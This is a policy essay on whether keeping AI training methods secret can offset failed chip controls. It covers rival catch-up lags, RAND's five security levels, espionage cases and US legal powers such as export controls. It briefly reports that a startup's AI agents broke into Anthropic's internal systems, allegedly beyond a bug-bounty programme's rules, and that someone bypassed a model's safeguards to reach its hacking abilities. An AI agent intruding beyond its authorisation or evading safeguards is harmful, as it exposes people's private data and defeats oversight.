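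OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the first of these models to September 2024 and the full o1 to 17 December. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's first release and five weeks after the full version. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek also released its weights and a paper explaining the training.

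The method had probably been secret for longer than that. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If this was the same line of work, OpenAI kept it secret for almost ten months before releasing o1 and for only about four months afterwards. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and roughly where to look.

How DeepSeek caught up is still in dispute. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Whatever the explanation, once DeepSeek published, every other developer had a working method. A secret therefore lasts only until the first developer willing to publish it finds it, even if the rival a government worries about is much slower.

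The number of capable developers then matters a great deal. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. Suppose thirty teams each had a 5% chance of finding a particular method within a year. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them would find it is

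1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Real teams read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above the 5% for a single team.

A developer can make a secret last longer by not selling the product, because rivals then have no product to study or imitate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. The interviewees also mentioned factors that work against secrecy, including the wish for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders already know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially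 models for internal use.

Publication has slowed but not stopped. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on how to train models efficiently across many sites, even though this research could directly weaken chip controls.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's skill even though its developer never learns how the stronger one was made, so keeping methods secret does not prevent distillation. The company that owns the stronger model instead has to control who can use it and look for customers collecting answers in bulk.

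Such measures may be having some effect. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, and says they may lag by up to nine months.

One reader of MIRI's analysis argued that fast catch-up has less dire consequences for governance if followers rely on distillation, because somebody must first use the compute to build the stronger model. Under a worldwide ban on large training runs, there would be no new stronger models to copy. The analysis compares training compute with test scores, so it cannot show how much of the catch-up came from distillation and how much from better methods.

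### The current lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

The lag varies by task. In July 2026 the US and British governments tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

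Its successor, released in October, has done better against older American models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model matched an Anthropic model from June in three simulated networks. The institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since.

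Other evidence suggests the gap between the two countries is growing. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, reports that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, compared with 4 points in January. Part of the increase may come from a new version of the index that gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. A gap in points also can't be converted directly into how many months one country is behind the other.

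Chinese developers seem to lag by between four and nine months. This lag doesn't measure what secrecy achieves, because they also have far fewer chips and would be behind even if they knew every method. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lag is months instead of years because the secrets leaked, as he predicted. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish leaks from independent discovery and distillation, and better security would help only against leaks.

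### What a lag is worth in chips

Suppose a rival's methods are L months behind and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. To match the leader's current model, the rival needs more compute by a factor of

k = r^(L/12).

The table gives k for the range of lags and for three of the published rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 9-month lag |
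|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 60-fold | 3.9 | 7.7 | 22 |

At the slowest rate, a rival six months behind can cancel the lag by doubling its chips, but at the fastest it would need almost eight times as many. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If Chinese methods were also six months behind, China's overall disadvantage would be about 12-fold at the slowest rate and 22-fold at the middle one.

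The formula also gives the lag needed to offset a failure of chip controls. If a rival's stock of chips grew tenfold, secrecy would have to keep its methods 25 months behind if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a year behind at 10-fold and seven months behind at 60-fold. Lags of four to nine months are long enough only if progress is near the top of the published range, and even then they are too short to give a hundredfold advantage.

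The fastest rate, 60-fold, measures catch-up, which relies partly on published methods, so it would fall if secrecy worked well. The table's figure of 7.7 therefore probably overestimates the value of a six-month lead in methods. MIRI's own central expectation for the following year was 20-fold, which would make a six-month lead worth a factor of 4.5, but its 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 200-fold.

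Aschenbrenner accepted that tighter security might slow American research by 10%, but argued that keeping 90% of the progress as a national advantage is better than keeping none. A 10% slowdown loses a little over a month of progress each year, which would erase a six-month lead in five years if rivals did not slow down as well. The tradeoff is worthwhile if American developers would otherwise lose most of their secrets to theft, but not if rivals mostly find the methods for themselves.

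A government that wants to stay ahead can benefit from even a short lag, as long as it can keep renewing the lag with new secrets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with less compute catch up, and suggests that proprietary methods could slow them substantially. They would still catch up eventually unless shared progress across the field stopped completely. If a government wants nobody to have a dangerous model, a six-month lag only delays that outcome by six months.

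Slowing the whole field would gain much more time, as in the sixteen-chip example. But nearly every capable developer would have to keep its methods secret, including Chinese companies that now publish their work to attract users and researchers. Even then, secrecy would work only if developers did not keep finding the same methods independently.

### Which failures secrecy can help with

Secrecy is most useful when a rival state has obtained chips but still lacks the best methods, because each secret kept from it limits what it can do with those chips. Secrecy is least useful once a model's weights have spread, although people who have only a copy may struggle to build a better model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, for example, that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the recipe.

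| How chip controls fail | What secrecy can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state buys, smuggles or makes many more chips | Raise the compute it needs, by a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for a six-month lag | The rival can invent methods itself, and more chips make that easier |
| Hidden chips under a treaty | Delay the date when a small cluster is enough | Secretive AI projects are harder for other states to inspect |
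| Training over many sites | Keep future improvements from spreading | The basic methods are public, and companies still publish more |
| Falling compute needs | Slow the spread of new methods | Nobody can recall published methods, and the holder of a secret keeps advancing |
| A new AI design that needs far less compute | Delay rivals for as long as the developer keeps both the design and its products private | Releasing a product shows that the design works |
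| Running models for longer | Very little, except for new refinements | DeepSeek and others have published workable methods |
| Release or theft of a dangerous model's weights | Almost nothing to stop people using the model, but it may hinder attempts to build a successor | The model's outputs can help train other models |

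## What would AI developers have to do to protect their methods?

Secrecy delays rivals only if a developer's own staff and systems can keep the secret. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a detailed study of what a company would probably have to do to protect a given insight against a given kind of attacker, from a hobbyist up to the intelligence service of a major power. They do not say which insights deserve protection.

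### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A model's weights are a very large set of files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. RAND's earlier framework for securing weights has five levels, and from the second level up, companies keep weights off laptops. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started to restrict the flow of data out of the systems holding its weights. Moving a terabyte of weights past such a limit takes a long time, which gives defenders a chance to notice. The limit does not stop someone from sending out a paragraph that describes a method.

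Methods are also rarely in one place. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief can get it from any of these sources. A company often can't restrict a method to its inventors, because the engineers who train and run the models need it too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight is harder to protect if it is simple, if many people need it, or if outsiders can infer it from how a product behaves. They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their study thought something as important as the Transformer's central idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to leak, though it may be less valuable.

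A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. The method can then improve every model the thief trains.

### What worried the experts

The study drew on twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others took part remotely. They judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and whether particular defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find where their proposed security levels were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts at length.

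The resulting list has 44 kinds of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws and compromised suppliers to physical break-ins. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights. Most of the six new ones involve people and what they say or display. They include former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, and surveillance from inside or outside a building.

The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information from people through methods such as bribery, blackmail and placing an agent in a job at the company. They also worried about employees revealing things by accident, such as at a conference or over dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

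The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these depend on the defender's mistakes, such as leaving a password exposed, setting up a system wrongly or forgetting to close a departing colleague's account. Fixing these mistakes is cheap compared with defending against a foreign intelligence service.

All of this is expert judgement. Four of the experts had expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research, so they were better placed to judge how a spy might get in than how much a restriction would slow research.

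### Five levels of protection

Each of the five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defines by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
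| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but more access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. The researchers think levels 1 to 4 would probably stop most of the attacks they address. For level 5, they say only that someone could plausibly claim this.

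Level 1 would hardly change employees' work. They would log in with a second form of identification and use private internal copies of AI models for testing. From level 2, teams would share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Employees would get security training, use approved channels for sensitive messages and follow a set procedure when they leave the company. The company would also control which of its methods appear in its models' training data, since a model might repeat them to a customer.

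At Level 3, the company makes this formal. It divides its secrets into codenamed compartments, lists who may access each one, and has those people sign a separate confidentiality agreement. Researchers can't work on their own laptops or plug in USB sticks, and they clear their desks before going home. Security staff make spot checks, screen new recruits for sensitive posts and use software that flags unusual behaviour. According to the paper, security-conscious defence contractors already work in roughly this way.

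Level 4 would change how employees work. Systems running the most sensitive methods have no internet connection, the buildings have no Wi-Fi, and people leave their phones outside certain rooms. Guards may search bags at the exit. No one can open the most sensitive material alone. Researchers with access to it must tell the company about relationships that could expose them to pressure, and need approval for foreign travel. Those in the most privileged roles must take holidays, so that whoever covers for them has a chance to notice anything odd. The company also circulates slightly different versions of a secret document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

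At level 5, nobody works on protected methods from home or discusses them outside approved rooms. Only people cleared under a single country's vetting system may see the methods, and the company does not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Staff in the most sensitive compartments have access to only one compartment each. The company may forbid some of these staff to travel to certain places and may require them to live on or next to the site.

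### Compartmentalisation in practice

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle of protecting insights. They illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

Suppose a researcher needs information about another team's recipe. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. At level 1, she reads it in the other team's files, as any employee could. At level 2, her manager asks the head of that team, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone in the recipe's compartment writes a summary that omits the techniques themselves, and the monitoring system raises an alert because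 the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she sends her request through administrators, and two people hand over the answer on a storage device at a set place.

An attacker who took over Dr Chen's account would get the recipe at level 1 but only a summary from level 2 upwards. Compartments also reduce the number of people who could leak the whole thing. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

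1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 87% for 200 people and 18% for twenty. The 1% is only an illustration, but for any small risk per person, cutting the number who know makes a large difference.

Compartments deprive people of information they could have used. Dr Chen receives only what somebody else thinks she needs. If nobody thought to include a useful detail, neither she nor the other team will find out that it would have helped. This is a serious problem in AI research, where progress often comes from combining work on data, model design and training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say level 5's rule of one compartment per person would be particularly hard for this reason.

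Compartments have to apply to software as well. An internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it.

### What developers do now

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably have the measures in levels 1 and 2 already. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies publish little about how they protect their methods. Some have gone further in certain areas. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could discuss certain projects, added fingerprint checks and moved some of its technology onto offline computers. During the development of o1, employees reportedly had to confirm that a colleague was on the project before talking about it in shared offices. Those measures resemble parts of levels 3 and 4, so a company can have some higher-level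 protections and still be at level 2 overall.

Known cases give some idea of how well such defences work. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole thousands of pages for the benefit of China, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that the main thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, when he still worked at Google, and that he uploaded the material to a personal account.

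He was therefore able to remove documents for about eleven months. Level 3 includes software that monitors for this kind of transfer. The documents concerned AI chip technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), so the case isn't evidence that China obtained anyone's training methods. It does show that prosecution is slow. Prosecution may deter other thieves, but it can't make a stolen method secret again, and the verdict came almost three years after April 2023. Many AI methods are no longer worth stealing after that long.

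In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software supplied by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and workplace chat messages on Slack. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

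Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding such flaws, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules and exaggerating its findings. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not touched source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*, considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

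The intrusion also suggests that RAND's classes of attacker, which are unchanged from its 2024 framework for securing model weights, may be out of date. If AI agents can find a way into a company's systems within hours, a small team may now be able to do what used to take a larger one, and a company that built its defences to stop attackers with a given budget may be less safe than it thinks.

The OpenAI case involved a conference room rather than a computer network. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found a recording device behind the room's television on 30 September. The FBI says camera footage showed an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which recorded him checking behind the television.

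He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on a product team, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). In November he pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had argued against releasing him, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The court has since freed him on bond, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Yildirim writes that the FBI is looking into whether he wanted information for the Saudi government, but the complaint doesn't describe what he planned to do with any recordings.

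OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is only partly reassuring, because a hidden microphone picks up conversations, and a conversation alone can reveal a method. Anthropic's statement about source code and weights is also only partly reassuring, because Cathedral had reached chat messages and meeting transcripts.

These cases are public because a company noticed something or the intruder announced it. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many thefts went unnoticed, so these cases can't show whether developers usually keep their secrets.

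### The leak that is legal

Employees take much of a company's knowledge with them when they leave, usually without breaking the law. In mid-2025, for example, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including people who had worked on o1. Some of what such people know is tacit knowledge, skill that they acquire by practice and can't fully write down. A competitor can get this knowledge by hiring them, even though a spy would struggle to steal it from a server.

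Employers outside California often use non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also covered clauses signed in other states.

Companies can still require confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets. For example, xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. But these cases are hard to win unless somebody copied files. A researcher who remembers which promising ideas failed in large models takes no files, and may not think of that knowledge as the company's property. California's courts have also declined to treat likely disclosure in a new job as sufficient reason to block the move.

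Compartments help much less with departures than with spies. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, the chance that at least one of twenty people who know a method will leave is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A company that has cut the number of people who know a secret from 200 to 20 will probably still see at least one of them leave in most years. Not all who leave will join a competitor, and many who do will keep their promise not to share the secret.

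Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend modest measures: confidentiality agreements, screening of departing employees, and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing secrets. Nothing they list for level 4 or 5 would stop an employee from resigning and joining a competitor.

A delay of a few months could matter, because Chinese developers seem to trail by only four to nine months. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was paying some departing researchers in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. By the end of a year away, much of what they knew would probably have reached competitors by other routes. A Californian company can make the same offer, but it generally can't require researchers to accept it.

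How much these moves matter depends on the purpose of the secrecy. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta doesn't take any secrets to China, and may speed up American research as a whole. But two companies now hold the secret, and it is only as safe as the weaker company's security. Moves abroad are a more direct problem, and non-compete clauses might not solve it even if California allowed them, because a California court order is hard to enforce in China.

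### Could a fast-moving company reach level 4 or 5?

The experts in RAND's study disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential to defend against states. The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

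The most obvious obstacle to level 5 is the workforce. MacroPolo, a research project that tracked AI talent, estimated that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Where people studied doesn't establish their nationality, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens. But US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, so a company that applied level 5 to its main research would have to exclude a large part of its best staff from that work. Some of them would probably leave, perhaps for the countries the company was trying to keep its methods from.

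Level 4 has no such rule about nationality, although US export law separately restricts some sharing with foreign staff. But Level 4's requirements to get approval for foreign travel and report personal relationships, a minor nuisance for someone whose family lives in Ohio, would be a serious burden for someone whose parents live in Shanghai.

The other obstacle is that tighter security could slow research. Suppose level 4 slowed a company's research by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner was willing to accept for the whole country. A company that adopted it alone would fall almost four months behind its American competitors in three years. It would also share the benefit with those competitors and the country, since they too gain if China learns less.

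This gives each company a reason to wait for the others. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, although AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring the same level of security from every frontier developer, or by paying for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect companies would need government help with some measures, such as vetting staff.

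Even a willing company couldn't do this quickly. Building shielded facilities, vetting staff and checking suppliers can take years, while a typical method may stay secret for only months. The company would therefore have to start before it knew which methods it would be protecting. If it waited until it discovered a theft, it could protect only methods it invented afterward.

Applying level 4 to only a few projects is more realistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for different levels within one company, for instance level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. A team of twenty working on a new AI design could move to an isolated building without disrupting everyone else. The isolation would be harder to maintain once the company wanted to use the design in its main model, because hundreds of engineers might then need to understand it. The strictest protection therefore suits methods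 that are still experimental, or that the company has decided not to use in products.

For everything else, level 3 is probably the most that a large developer could adopt without becoming a very different kind of organisation. Its measures are aimed at criminals, industrial spies and disloyal employees, but a government that turned to secrecy because a rival state had obtained enough chips would worry about that state's intelligence agencies, which RAND assigns to levels 4 and 5. Level 3 would still make those agencies' work harder, because they also rely on careless employees and ordinary insiders. However, an agency that failed with one employee could try another, and the most capable states can each run more than a hundred operations a year of the size that level 4 is designed to stop.

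## What legal powers do governments have over algorithms?

A company's security rules bind only its own staff and partners. They can't stop a competitor from publishing the same method, and some companies prefer to publish their methods. To keep a method secret, a government would need legal power over people who had never agreed to its terms. In the United States, the closest existing powers come from laws on nuclear weapons, patents and exports.

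| US power | What triggers it | Does it reach a company's training method today? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | Only if the company applies |
| Export controls on technology | Someone sends the information abroad | Yes, but few transfers need a licence |
| Deemed-export rule | Someone in the US shares it with a foreign national | Yes, but few transfers need a licence |

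### Secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using nuclear weapons, or producing nuclear material, is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". No official has to classify it, and the rule covers even a physicist working alone without government money. The information stays secret until the government declassifies it.

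Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find that no agency has similar standing authority to classify AI research. The ordinary classification system covers information the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, so it could apply to work under a Pentagon contract but not to a method a company developed on its own. Under recent Supreme Court decisions, agencies also need clear permission from Congress before they settle questions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

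"If Chip Controls Fail" treats the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable model for an algorithmic secrecy law, but someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs nuclear material, which governments control tightly. AI secrecy would have no equivalent barrier behind it if chip controls had failed.

### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions. Under its current text, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order normally lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. The owner can appeal to the Secretary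 of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention despite the order can forfeit it.

Patents are public, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret has no reason to apply for one. The Act is therefore most likely to affect a company that planned to disclose its method and applied for a patent first.

### Exports and deemed exports

US export controls cover information as well as goods. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether sharing it requires a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going and who will receive it. The control list has no general entry for AI training methods, so an American company can usually explain such a method to its engineers in London without a licence. It would need a licence to explain the same method to a company on a US blacklist.

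The Commerce Department can add requirements quickly. In January 2020 it used a temporary category to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

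A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the export rules, treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The release can happen through a conversation or by letting the person see a screen that reveals the technology. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

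If Commerce required a licence for a training method, the deemed-export rule would affect many of the people working on it. More than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, according to *Under the Radar* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Companies could apply for licences for these researchers or keep them away from the method. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends a system that universities and defence contractors already use, in which the employer screens staff, logs access and trains people in the rules. This system adds cost but need not exclude foreign researchers altogether.

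### The exemption for published work

The export rules do not cover information that is already public and can be passed on without limits. They also do not cover a paper submitted to a journal or conference in the hope of publication, even if the reviewers are abroad. Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, is also exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

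Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions. Berkeley Lab's staff guidance, *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, says the exemption does not apply if a sponsor must approve publication or if the project limits who may take part by citizenship. A result also becomes subject to the export rules once a company decides to keep it proprietary.

A company might therefore need a licence to explain a method to one Chinese engineer in California, but not to publish it for everyone in China to read. Export controls can reinforce a secret that a company already wants to keep, but they can't make an unwilling company keep one. To do that, the government would have to narrow the exemption for published information, as it tried with encryption, or go to court to stop publication, as it tried with the hydrogen bomb.

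### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government said the article contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and asked a federal court to block publication.

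US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government must show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In March 1979 the trial judge in *United States v. The Progressive* decided that a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design met this test, and he banned its publication. He accepted that the article would not let just anyone build a bomb, but thought it could help a country build one sooner.

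The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. According to Mark and Scher, this is the only case in which a court has directly addressed the born-secret rule, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

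The case is only partly encouraging for someone who wants to protect AI methods. The judge restrained private speech built from public sources, and the ban held for about six months. Many AI methods don't stay secret much longer than that anyway. But the government couldn't stop other people from reaching the same answer, and by suing, it publicly confirmed that Morland's article was broadly right.

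### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper describing it and its source code, the version people write and read. The government told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

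A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeal court agreed that requiring a licence for Bernstein's code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before it could rule, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding decision.

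In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Code therefore has some protection, but possibly less than an essay about the same algorithm.

The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list, though exporters of stronger products had to promise a way for authorities to recover the keys. By January 2000 companies could sell most encryption products abroad, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the changes, arguing that foreign customers could already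 buy strong encryption from other countries.

The export rules still reflect the dispute. They do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they can cover the same code in electronic form, even after publication. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, used this distinction to export its source code as printed books. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

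### What this implies for AI papers and code

A ban on publishing an AI paper would face the same presumption against prior restraint as the ban on Morland's article. Mark and Scher doubt that such a ban would survive without hard evidence of danger. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was beyond dispute in 1979, whereas much of the feared harm from AI is still a forecast. A training method also leads to harm only if someone uses it to train a model and someone then misuses that model or loses control of it. The damage would therefore be hard to call direct or immediate, though it could well be irreparable.

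Model weights are easier to regulate than training algorithms. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. They think the government could lawfully require approval before a company releases a model if the scheme had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

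These are predictions, since no court has ruled on either question. If they are right, the First Amendment gives the government the most freedom to restrict weights and the least to restrict methods, which are also harder than weights for companies to guard.

The government has more power over people who consent. It can require secrecy from staff with security clearances and from companies that take classified contracts. So it could get much of the secrecy it wants by paying for research or by persuading companies to submit papers for voluntary review.

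### The rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to apply export controls to AI models generally. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it covered only closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Already published weights were exempt, and the new classification did not cover training methods.

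The rule took effect on 13 January, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Yet the rule was still formally in the regulations a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the classification for weights disappeared only with the November 2026 rule on renting chips. The government therefore never tested in practice whether it could control weights this way.

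### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

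The order followed a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gained access to its hacking abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyberweapon usable. But Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

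Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

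The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

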